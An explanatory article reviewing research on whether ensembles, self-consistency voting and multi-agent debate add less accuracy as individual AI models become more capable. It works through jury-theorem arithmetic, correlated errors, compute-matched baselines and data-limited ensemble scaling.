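# Whether gains from model ensembles and multi-agent debate shrink as individual models grow more capable

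## What are ensembles, self-consistency and multi-agent debate, and why might stronger models need them less?

An artificial superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any human. Writers disagree about whether humanity should ever give a single such system authority. One argument against it is that a mind deciding alone has nobody to point out its mistakes, while many independent minds have different blind spots and catch each other's errors. One reply is that these minds need each other only because each of them is weak. On this view, a mind that reasoned well enough would find its own errors, and consulting many advisers would slow it down while adding little.

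A reader commenting on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post arguing that humans are still too flawed to build very powerful AI, credits moral progress to ideas spreading through "a distributed network of humans, all with different blind spots". *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on how power might end up distributed among advanced AIs, argues that if many AIs of similar power coexist, people can learn from a flawed first one and do better with the next, whereas a single all-controlling AI has to be right from the start.

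Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents both sides of the dispute. Forethought expects powerful people to reflect better on their values when equals disagree with them, partly because a lone ruler tends to end up surrounded by flatterers. But it also imagines a "superreflector", a powerholder who instructs superintelligent AI to build the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought expects that one such person would get all the benefit of having real advocates for rare views, and more.

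Whether stronger models need ensembles and debate less depends on what makes a model weak. Economists call people's inability to fully work out the best choice bounded rationality, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a description that attributes it mainly to limits of "computational and predictive ability". If those limits cause most errors, more capable models should gain less from ensembles and debate. But ability alone may not remove errors with other causes, such as misleading evidence that all the models share.

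Machine learning offers a partial test of whether groups help less as their members grow more capable. Researchers can't gradually raise a human jury's ability and rerun the same trial, but they can come close with AI models. They give a weaker and a stronger model the same questions, have each answer alone and then in a group, and measure how much the group adds at each level of ability. The test is only partial because exam questions have answer keys, which questions about values mostly lack, and because copies of one model are less independent than separate people. Researchers can also test only existing models.

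### One question, several ways to answer it

One arithmetic problem can illustrate all the methods. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this problem to illustrate debate.

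The single-agent baseline is the score that a group of models has to beat. It is the share of a test's questions that one model, working alone, gets right with a single answer to each.

The oldest of the practices averages the outputs of separately trained neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. An ensemble is any set of models whose outputs someone combines into one answer, by averaging or by vote. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out a simple recipe for the kind now called a deep ensemble. Take several networks of the same design (they recommend five), start each from different random settings, train each separately on the same data in a different random order, and average the probabilities that they assign to each possible answer. Suppose the chest question came with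 three choices and three networks assigned these probabilities:

| | 225 | 560 | 595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Network B | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Network C | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Network B alone would answer 225. The average favours 595, because the other two networks do not share B's mistake.

A single language model can supply all the answers for an ensemble. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random each choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks others, so two attempts at the same question can follow different lines of reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step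 by step, sampled 40 answers at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. They described this as a "self-ensemble" that works on top of a single model.

Self-consistency uses a plurality vote, so the most common answer wins even with fewer than half the votes. Suppose ten samples on the chest question give the correct answer, 595, four times, 560 three times, 225 twice, and 805 once (the total for someone who reads "35 fewer" as "35 more"). The model then has about a 40% chance of being right on a single attempt at this question, but the vote returns the right answer. Wang and colleagues expected this to happen often, because correct lines of reasoning all end at the same number while wrong ones tend to end at different numbers.

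The voters can also be different models. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes an online shopping system that uses three models with different designs. If two agree, the system uses their answer, and if all three differ, it uses the answer with the highest average probability. One pair of these models disagreed on 14.2% of the test examples, where the third model's vote can decide the answer. On the chest question, one model might misread the line about emeralds and answer 560 while the other two answer 595.

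In multi-agent debate, the members communicate. Several instances of a model, called agents, first answer alone. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its response, and this step repeats for one or more rounds. In an example from Du and colleagues about counting the gems in a chest, one agent first answers 225 and the other 595. On its second attempt, the first agent adopts the correct count of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. On its third attempt, it accepts 595.

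Du and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on grade-school maths problems. Three debating agents scored 85%, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for one agent, each with a margin of error of about four points. They also found questions on which every agent began with a wrong answer but the debate ended at the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. The agents tended to agree too readily, though, and prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

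Agent teams extend the idea to long tasks. An agent team is a set of model instances that divide or share a job of many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of twenty programming subtasks. Larger teams finished sooner when most subtasks were independent, but were hardly any faster when most had to wait for earlier ones. If the chest were one of thousands in a warehouse, a team could split the chests among its members and assign one member to recheck the totals. Only the rechecking corrects errors, and splitting the chests would save time even if no agent made mistakes.

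### When errors cancel and when they do not

The case for voting goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, stated the first jury theorem. Suppose a group votes between two options, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where any one toss may mislead but the bias shows over many tosses. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when voters are more often wrong than right, so three who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 35% of the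 time.

All this depends on the errors being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other may still tend to make the same mistakes, because they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty concepts. Language models also share influences, above all the overlapping text they are trained on. If the wording of the chest question leads the model to subtract 35 from the emeralds in most samples, the wrong answer, 560, wins the vote, and drawing more samples makes that result more certain.

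Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions in a multiple-choice test. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Equal weighting may also have lowered the vote's score, since it lets many weaker models outvote the best one.

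Choosing an ensemble's members for diversity helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 groups chosen for diversity with groups of equal capability, and the diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The difference was often slight, at 0.2 per hundred questions on grade-school maths and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. It was largest, at 4.3 per hundred, on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. There, however, the diverse groups mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, leaving 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered and getting slightly fewer right.

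### Why a stronger model might gain less from a group

One reason stronger models may need these methods less is that their attempts already agree. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of maths problems, using a second model to pick the most consistent of the sampled answers. Accuracy was 98% with one attempt, 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with fifteen, at roughly fifteen times the cost of one. Loo argues that voting adds little when the answers are nearly identical. But the model had only two points left to gain, and Loo concedes that the problems may be too easy for it. Fifteen samples still cut its error rate from 2% to 0.4%.

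Three years earlier, stronger models had seemed to benefit more. Wang and colleagues found that self-consistency raised scores on arithmetic tests by about 3 to 6 points for their smallest model and about 9 to 23 points for two much larger ones. The smallest model got only 4% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered once, so correct answers seldom came up often enough to win a vote.

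Gains from debate may similarly rise and then fall as models grow more capable. *L-MAD* (2026) tested the same debate set-up on legal reasoning with models of varying skill. Debate lowered the accuracy of a weak model, Llama3.1-8B, and raised that of two more capable ones, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B. For models near the top of the range, self-consistency with a single model did as well as debate or marginally better. Models from different developers differ in more than skill, so the pattern cannot be attributed to skill alone.

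A second reason is that stronger models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. If that holds generally, the few mistakes that strong models still make are the kind that a vote among them is least able to correct.

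A single larger model can also replace an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four small image-recognition networks with one larger network. The two performed almost equally well, and they tended to improve on a single small network's predictions on the same images as each other.

As single models become more capable, the advantage of a group could persist if strong models still make mistakes that differ from one another. It could also shrink, as each improvement in the single model leaves the group less to add, or disappear beyond some level of ability at which one model does as well as many.

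## What would count as the gains shrinking?

Suppose a vote among three copies of a model raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and a vote among three copies of a better model raises it from 95% to 99%. The gain has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, but the share of the single model's errors that voting removes has grown from half to four-fifths.

The absolute gain is the group's accuracy minus the single model's, in percentage points. The relative error reduction is the share of the single model's errors that the group removes. Someone deciding whether to pay for extra answers will mostly care about the absolute gain. The relative reduction is more relevant to the dispute over whether capable models still correct each other, because it concerns the mistakes that a capable model still makes.

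The choice of measure can decide whether a group seems to help or harm. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' results for nine models. Each model was tested alone and in a team on twenty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software. The teams scored 1.7 points lower on average. On a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, the average slightly favoured the teams, because one weak model rose from 5% alone to 35% in a team.

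### The arithmetic of a three-way vote

The usual formula for what a vote adds comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. Take three of Condorcet's independent voters, each right with probability p on a question with two answers. Call one of them A and ask when the majority differs from A's own answer. The vote rescues A when A is wrong and both others are right, which happens with probability (1 − p)p². It overrules a correct A when both others are wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − p)². In every other case the majority agrees with A. Subtracting the harm from the help gives the absolute gain:

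p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At 80% accuracy, the vote corrects A's answer on 12.8% of questions and overrules a correct answer from A on 3.2%, for a gain of 9.6 points. The gain is negative when p is below 0.5 and zero at 0.5. It peaks at about 9.6 points near p = 0.79, then falls to zero at p = 1.

Dividing the gain by the single voter's error rate, 1 − p, gives the relative error reduction, p(2p − 1). Once p is above one half, this reduction keeps rising towards 100% as p approaches 1.

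| Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the majority | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 points | 12% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 points | 48% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 points | 86% |

As each voter's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the two measures move in opposite directions. A voter that is right 95% of the time seldom needs correcting, but when it is wrong, the other two are very likely to be right.

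The peak's position depends on group size. With five independent voters, the largest gain is 14.7 points, near p = 0.76. Once p passes one half, a very large group removes almost every error, so its absolute gain is close to 1 − p and falls steadily as p rises. A study of large votes could therefore show the absolute gain shrinking over a range of ability where a study of three-way votes shows it growing.

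The threshold of one half also applies only to questions with two answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems describes List and Goodin's generalisation to more options, in which each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one.

### When the voters share mistakes

Independence is the assumption that language models are least likely to meet. To relax it, suppose that with probability c all three voters give the same answer, which is right with probability p, and that otherwise they answer independently. When they share an answer, the vote gives the same result as A alone, so there is no gain. Sharing answers this way therefore multiplies both the absolute gain and the relative error reduction by 1 − c.

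Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) use the same model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* and point out that c equals the correlation between any two voters' results. Researchers can estimate c by running several agents on the same questions and checking how often they succeed and fail together.

A weaker model could have either of two successors, both right 95% of the time. Errors across copies of the first successor are as correlated as they were for the weaker model, but copies of the second fail together far more often.

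| | Accuracy of one voter | Error correlation, c | Absolute gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 0.4 | 5.8 points | 29% |
| Stronger model, same correlation | 95% | 0.4 | 2.6 points | 51% |
| Stronger model, higher correlation | 95% | 0.8 | 0.9 points | 17% |

The absolute gain falls for both successors, partly because a stronger model makes fewer errors to correct. Its fall alone therefore doesn't show whether the stronger model's copies have become worse at correcting each other. The relative reduction distinguishes the two cases, rising from 29% to 51% if the correlation stays at 0.4 and falling to 17% if the correlation doubles. In this example, it drops below 29% only when the correlation passes about 0.66, so a fall in the relative reduction means that errors have become more alike. Whether this happens in real models as they improve has to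 be measured.

Correlated errors can wipe out nearly all of the benefit of voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined buy-or-sell calls on shares by three models from different developers, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.96, it was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single voter with the models' average accuracy.

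*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats samples from a single model as independent once the question is fixed, since no sample sees another. The samples are then correlated only because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 80%. If it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its samples are uncorrelated, and enough votes will bring its accuracy close to 100%. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, the correlation is 1 and more votes won't help.

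Real models fall between these extremes. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, on two-answer questions, voting among any number of samples can improve accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p) times one minus the correlation. That limit is 19 points for the weaker model in the table and 1.9 points for the stronger model with the higher correlation.

Their account also explains why Condorcet's prediction that a large jury's majority vote will almost certainly be right fails in practice. Even if voters' average accuracy is above one half, most of them may be misled on some questions, and a larger jury does worse on those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial with a lying witness.

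The shared-answer model, with its single number c, has its own weakness. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with equal accuracy and equal pairwise correlation can produce very different majorities. For three voters with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, the majority could be right anywhere from 70.4% to 89.6% of the time. It reaches 89.6% if voters fail only alone or all together, because the vote corrects every lone mistake. It falls to 70.4% if mistakes usually come from two voters at once, who outvote the third. The shared-answer model gives 85.8%. Its formula is a good guide to the direction of the effect, but predicting a real group's score requires knowing how often two voters fail together and how often all three do.

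### Compared with what?

Researchers often compare a group's answer with a single answer from one model. This baseline shows the total benefit of the group but not its source. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten model calls, and ten calls might have helped even without debate.

Comparing debate with a vote over as many samples from a single model as there are agents removes part of that ambiguity. The vote gives the single model several attempts but no communication, so any remaining difference suggests an effect of the agents reading each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over fourteen pairings of a model with a test. A single answer scored 67.0%, debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five samples 74.7%. Debate looks useful compared with the single answer but slightly harmful compared with the vote, and he finds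 the same reversal elsewhere in his audit of published studies.

A debate can use more computation than the same number of separate samples, because the debaters also have to read and answer one another. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small model debated for three rounds and used as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as about 22 separate samples. A matched-compute test would compare that debate with a vote over 22 samples, or with one model allowed to reason for as long as the debate lasted.

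Matching computation between a team and a single agent requires choosing what to count. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent, which makes one model call per step, with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, which makes two or three. Equal numbers of attempts at a task would give the team two or three times the computation, so the comparison fixes the total number of calls. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, count only the tokens that agents write. Their single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for giving each member the same instructions to read.

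Comparing a debate with a vote can be informative even when the two use different amounts of computation. If the vote uses less and does at least as well, the debate has shown no advantage from communication. But if the debate does better than a vote that used less computation, a larger vote might have matched it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore credits a group with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much computation.

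The matched-compute comparison is also the most demanding for a group, because the single model can use the same amount of compute in whatever way works best. Liu and colleagues compare using a compute budget to strengthen one agent with using it to add agents. In their model of numerical estimates, agents report in groups of three, and each group's average passes up to the next level. If messages lose no information, doubling the number of agents removes about 28% of the squared error when the correlation is 0.4, but only about 9% when it is 0.8. Adding agents is the better choice only if it reduces error faster than giving one agent the same extra computation.

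A group of models might therefore do better than one quick answer from a strong model, but no better than that same model given equal reasoning time. One study could report the first result and another the second without contradicting each other.

### When the test hides the gain

In Loo's experiment, the single model scored 98%, so voting could add little. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer reliably show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language-model tests, and more often in older ones.

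Small gains near the ceiling are also hard to tell from chance. In the table of correlated voters, voting raised the weaker model's score by 5.8 points. If the single model and the group took separate tests of equal difficulty, each test would need about 330 questions for that gain to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. The stronger model with the higher correlation gained 0.9 points, so each test would need about 4,600 questions. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question on one test reduces both numbers, but the stronger model still needs several times as many questions as the weaker one. A short test can therefore show no significant gain for a strong model even when the vote removes a sixth of its errors.

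Relative error reduction has this problem too, because some recorded errors come from faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked questions from fifteen popular tests and found wrong answer keys, contradictions and ambiguities. On most of the tests, these flaws accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

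Suppose the answer key is wrong for 4% of a test's questions, no model gives those wrong answers, and a group always removes half of the real errors. A model that scores 80% has 20 recorded errors per hundred questions, 16 of them real. The group removes eight, an apparent reduction of 40%. A model that scores 94% has six recorded errors, two of them real. The group removes one, an apparent reduction of 17%. The group removes the same share of real errors in both cases, but its measured benefit falls by more than half.

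The last few errors on a test can include real model mistakes, even when others come from faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues found that most of the leading models of early 2025 failed a simple question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink". These models answered that "it" referred to the pen instead of the coffee. A vote among the leading models would have produced the same wrong answer, and a researcher who dismissed the remaining errors as noise would have missed the mistake.

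Another problem with comparing an old model and a new one on the same test is that the test is easier for the better model. Suppose we take a majority vote among three independent copies of each model. On a hard test, the old model scores 60% and the new one 80%, so the absolute gain from voting doubles from 4.8 to 9.6 points. On an easy test, the old model scores 80% and the new one 95%, so the gain falls from 9.6 to 4.3 points. The same improvement in the model can therefore make voting look more or less useful, depending on the test. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues saw larger gains for larger models in 2022, when the tests were hard even for those models, and Loo saw small gains in 2025.

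One remedy is to give the stronger model harder questions, so that both models score about 80% alone. Any difference in the gain must then come from how their errors are distributed. But harder questions may also differ in kind. For instance, more of them may mislead every copy of a model at once. Testing both models at several levels of difficulty is therefore safer than using one matched pair of tests.

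Luck can also make gains appear to shrink. Studies often plot each model's gain against its single-agent score, but the gain is the group's score minus that same single-agent score. A model that scores well alone by luck will therefore look both more capable and less helped by the group. Yang and Shi prove that the fitted line then tends to slope downwards even if ability has no effect on the gain. If a fifth of the variation in single-agent scores is luck, a model that scores ten points higher alone will seem to gain two points less from the group.

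Yang and Shi avoid this by judging each model's ability from its scores on other kinds of task. They simulated studies in which ability had no effect on the gain, each covering 18 pairings of a model with a type of task. The usual method wrongly detected a decline in 20% of the simulated studies, compared with 7% for theirs. However, scores on other tasks are a noisier guide to ability, so their method is somewhat less sensitive and tends to make a real decline look smaller than it is.

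## Do ensembles of separately trained networks still help when each network is large?

Deep ensembles average the probabilities given by separately trained networks of the same design. They are the simplest groups to test because their members never communicate and researchers can make every member larger. The 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell presented the method mainly as a way to measure uncertainty. According to Abe and colleagues, the paper showed that the probabilities a deep ensemble assigns match how often it is right. Later studies found deep ensembles less overconfident than rival methods on data unlike the training data. Researchers credited the disagreement among members, which a single network seemed unable to provide.

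### Averaging removes disagreement and leaves shared error

A short identity shows what an average can and cannot fix. Score each prediction by its Brier error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities assigned and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). Then

ensemble error = average member error − disagreement

where disagreement is the members' average squared distance from their common average. Krogh and Vedelsby published the rule in 1995 for numerical predictions, and Abe and colleagues use this version for probabilities. It holds exactly for the three networks that earlier answered the question about gems:

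| | Brier error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.335 | 0.035 |
| Network B | 0.860 | 0.185 |
| Network C | 0.215 | 0.065 |
| Mean of the three | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| Ensemble | 0.375 | |

Disagreement can't be negative, so by this measure an ensemble is never worse than the average of its members. It can be worse than its best member, and here both A and C have lower error than the ensemble. That matters less for a deep ensemble, whose members are about equally good. If all three networks had made the same mistake, the disagreement would be zero and averaging would have changed nothing.

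Whether ensembles still help large networks therefore depends on whether disagreement falls faster than error as the networks grow. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, studied the same comparison for majority votes. Their disagreement-error ratio is the rate at which two randomly chosen members give different answers, divided by the members' average error rate. They prove that the relative error reduction from a vote cannot exceed this ratio and, on questions with two possible answers, is at least the ratio minus one. The proof assumes that, within any given margin, votes go the right way at least as often as the wrong way, which held in the ensembles they checked.

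On two-answer questions, an ensemble can gain no more than the limit Fortuna and Bertalanič derived from error correlation. For a model that is right 95% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8 between copies, that limit is 1.9 points, or 38% of the single model's errors.

Theisen and colleagues then measured the ratio as they varied the capacity of the members. With simple models built on random features, the relative error reduction peaked when the members were just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and it fell as they grew further. Among image-recognition networks, ensembles whose members fitted the training data perfectly also gained distinctly less, and the ratio dropped below one only in these ensembles. For 25 copies of BERT, a language model that is large compared with the datasets used to fine-tune it, the ratio was below one on all seven language tasks.

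These results favour the view that combining models becomes redundant as each one grows more capable. The gain shrinks in relative terms, so a test's ceiling can't explain the decline. But the results come from networks that have memorised their training data. With decision trees, the gain from combining them stays constant once each tree fits the data, because the trees then stop growing.

### The case that one larger network can replace the ensemble

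Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small image-recognition networks with one larger network that performed about as well overall. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on the usual test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as it would have been between two ensembles with the same overall performance.

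They also tested the two benefits that had seemed unique to ensembles. The members' predictions disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual networks' predictions were equally uncertain, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The extra disagreement therefore came from greater uncertainty in each network's predictions, which can also be measured with a single network.

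Ensembles were also supposed to be more robust, meaning that their accuracy would hold up better when the test data change. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite well. The same relationship held for ensembles, so they were no more robust than a single network that was equally accurate on familiar images, even when they mixed different designs. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

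*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for these findings. The paper studies a simplified network, called a random-feature model, that predicts a number from a weighted sum of randomly chosen features of the input. Training adjusts only the weights. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training settles on the smallest. Each member of an ensemble has its own random features but is trained on the same examples.

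The average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one model with infinitely many features, under the mild assumptions that extreme feature values are rare and that the features are varied enough to fit any set of training answers. Earlier proofs mostly required Gaussian features, which real networks generally don't have.

Dern and colleagues also compare an ensemble of M models with D features each to a single model with all M × D features, keeping the parameter budget fixed. With high probability, they bound the squared difference between their predictions by one term proportional to 1/D and another that depends on how much certainty is required. They say the difference becomes negligible as D grows.

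Ensembling and enlarging a single model have similar effects because both reduce the variance that comes from drawing features at random. Averaging M models divides this variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features does roughly the same. With Gaussian features and N training examples, the variance of a model with D features is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), so the single larger model has slightly lower variance than the ensemble. For 12 examples and four members with 200 features each, a single model with 800 features has about 5% less variance than the ensemble.

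Real networks behaved similarly in a small experiment. Dern and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of Californian housing data. Ensembles of these networks had roughly the same error as larger single networks with the same total number of parameters. The theory covers only models with fixed features and little or no regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely).

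Lobacheva and colleagues (2020) found in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* that one large image network may perform worse than several medium-sized ones with the same total number of parameters. Dividing the parameters makes each network weaker, so it helps only when averaging the networks' predictions improves performance more than widening a single network would.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gap between the loss in those experiments and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/M^0.8, where M is the number of members. On that curve, four networks achieve about two-thirds of the improvement over a single network that infinitely many would.

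### When data runs out before computation does

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that size cannot replace an ensemble. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train language models grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They therefore ask how to train the best model when data is fixed and computation is unlimited. Most of their experiments use 200 million tokens of web text, which is very little for a language model.

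They measure loss, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token. A model with a loss of 3.43 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 3.17, the equivalent is about 24 tokens.

With the standard training recipe, making a single model larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted the training text. Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. The largest models needed about thirty times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as models grew. The curve levels off at 3.43, the projected lowest loss for a single model of any size trained on the same text.

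An ensemble that averaged the outputs of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models did better than that projected limit. The three models have 900 million parameters in total, fewer than the largest single model in the study.

| Training method, all on the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual recipe, best result found | 3.75 |
| One model with tuned weight decay, as size grows without limit | 3.43 |
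| 300M-parameter models, as their number grows without limit | 3.34 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Tuned members, as both their size and their number grow without limit | 3.17 |

The improvement from 3.34 to 3.27 came from training each member of a large ensemble for more passes over the text, and with less weight decay, than is best for a single model. Each member then overfits the training text, but averaging removes much of the damage.

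Ensembling still helped when the members were larger. At 300 million parameters, the best single model has a loss of 3.57 and the tuned ensemble has a limit of 3.27, so averaging can lower the loss by up to 0.30. For members of unlimited size, the projected gain is 0.26. Kim and colleagues' separate projections for unlimited data level off at a loss of around 1.9. If 1.9 is taken as the lowest achievable loss, averaging removes about 18% of the avoidable loss at 300 million parameters and a projected 17% at unlimited size.

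The weakest models did not benefit most from ensembling either. Even an unlimited ensemble of 150-million-parameter models, the smallest that Kim and colleagues tested, is projected to do worse than the 3.43 limit for a single model. Members had to reach a certain size before adding more of them could make up for their individual weaknesses.

The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes and at most five members per ensemble, and the last figure in the table is extrapolated from other extrapolations. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the single-model limit changed by at most 0.02. The result for three models is more reliable because it was measured, and only the limit it beats is extrapolated.

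The benefit extends to test scores. Kim and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three maths tests, while ensembles of two and eight copies averaged 38.8% and 40.6%. A single copy trained once on the full 73 billion tokens, with the settings of an earlier study, averaged 39.2%.

Later studies support the result, although they too used small datasets. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models on 100 million tokens. With the same training computation, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide. Baron and colleagues used the same amount of text and retuned the training settings at each scale. The loss of their ensembles kept falling with more computation after single models had stopped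 improving.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models, with 1.8 billion parameters each, again on 100 million tokens. Eight separately trained models reached a loss of 3.048 after a combined 256 passes over the text. A second method used 128 snapshots from only two training runs, training most of them partly to imitate the previous snapshot and weighting each by how much it helped the ensemble. It reached 3.003 after the same number of passes and matched the eight separate models after about 56. Both methods average many models, so these results compare ways of building an ensemble, not an ensemble with a single model.

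### Whether parameters or data are fixed

The studies appear to conflict in large part because they hold different things fixed. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of equal performance, and Dern and colleagues compared them with single networks of equal parameter count. In both cases, the single network could still improve by growing. Kim and colleagues fixed the data and scaled single models towards the point where growth no longer helps. Two 300-million-parameter models are better than one 600-million-parameter model only when the larger model gains little from its extra size.

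That can't be the whole explanation, because Dern and colleagues' result for fixed data and unlimited size predicts no difference. The rest of the explanation is most likely that real networks learn their own features. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li for data in which any one of several features is enough to classify most examples. In this theory, a single network tends to learn only one of those features, while separately trained networks tend to learn different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of the features in the data. Random-feature models can't show this effect, because training never changes their features.

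However, ensembles of random-feature models can have an advantage under other conditions. Yang and colleagues write an ensemble's error as the error its members share plus the remainder divided by the number of members. They study the special case of models with exactly as many features as training examples. As training continues, the shared error levels off but the remainder keeps growing. Averaging reduces the remainder, so members of a larger ensemble can often benefit from longer training. The remainder stops growing if the ratio of features to examples is fixed at a value other than one.

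Most large language models have been trained on far more text than Kim and colleagues allowed, usually in about one pass. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens becomes the better use of computation at about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 7,000 times the 3 × 10^15 or so needed for a standard single pass with one parameter for every 20 tokens. For ten trillion tokens the factor is more than 2,000, though this extends the rule far beyond the datasets it was based on. A developer with plenty of fresh text would do better to train one larger model.

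Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, examined publicly available models, most of which were not short of data in this way. They divided a model's avoidable loss into the part that averaging removes and the part the ensemble members share. Both shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one family, where the members differ only in their random seeds, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in model size cuts the removable part by about 31% and the shared part by about 42%.

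As the networks grow, the absolute gain from an ensemble therefore falls while the relative gain rises, as happened with the independent voters in Condorcet's theorem. This is partly because the networks' disagreement shrinks more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict, so those tokens account for a growing share of the disagreement.

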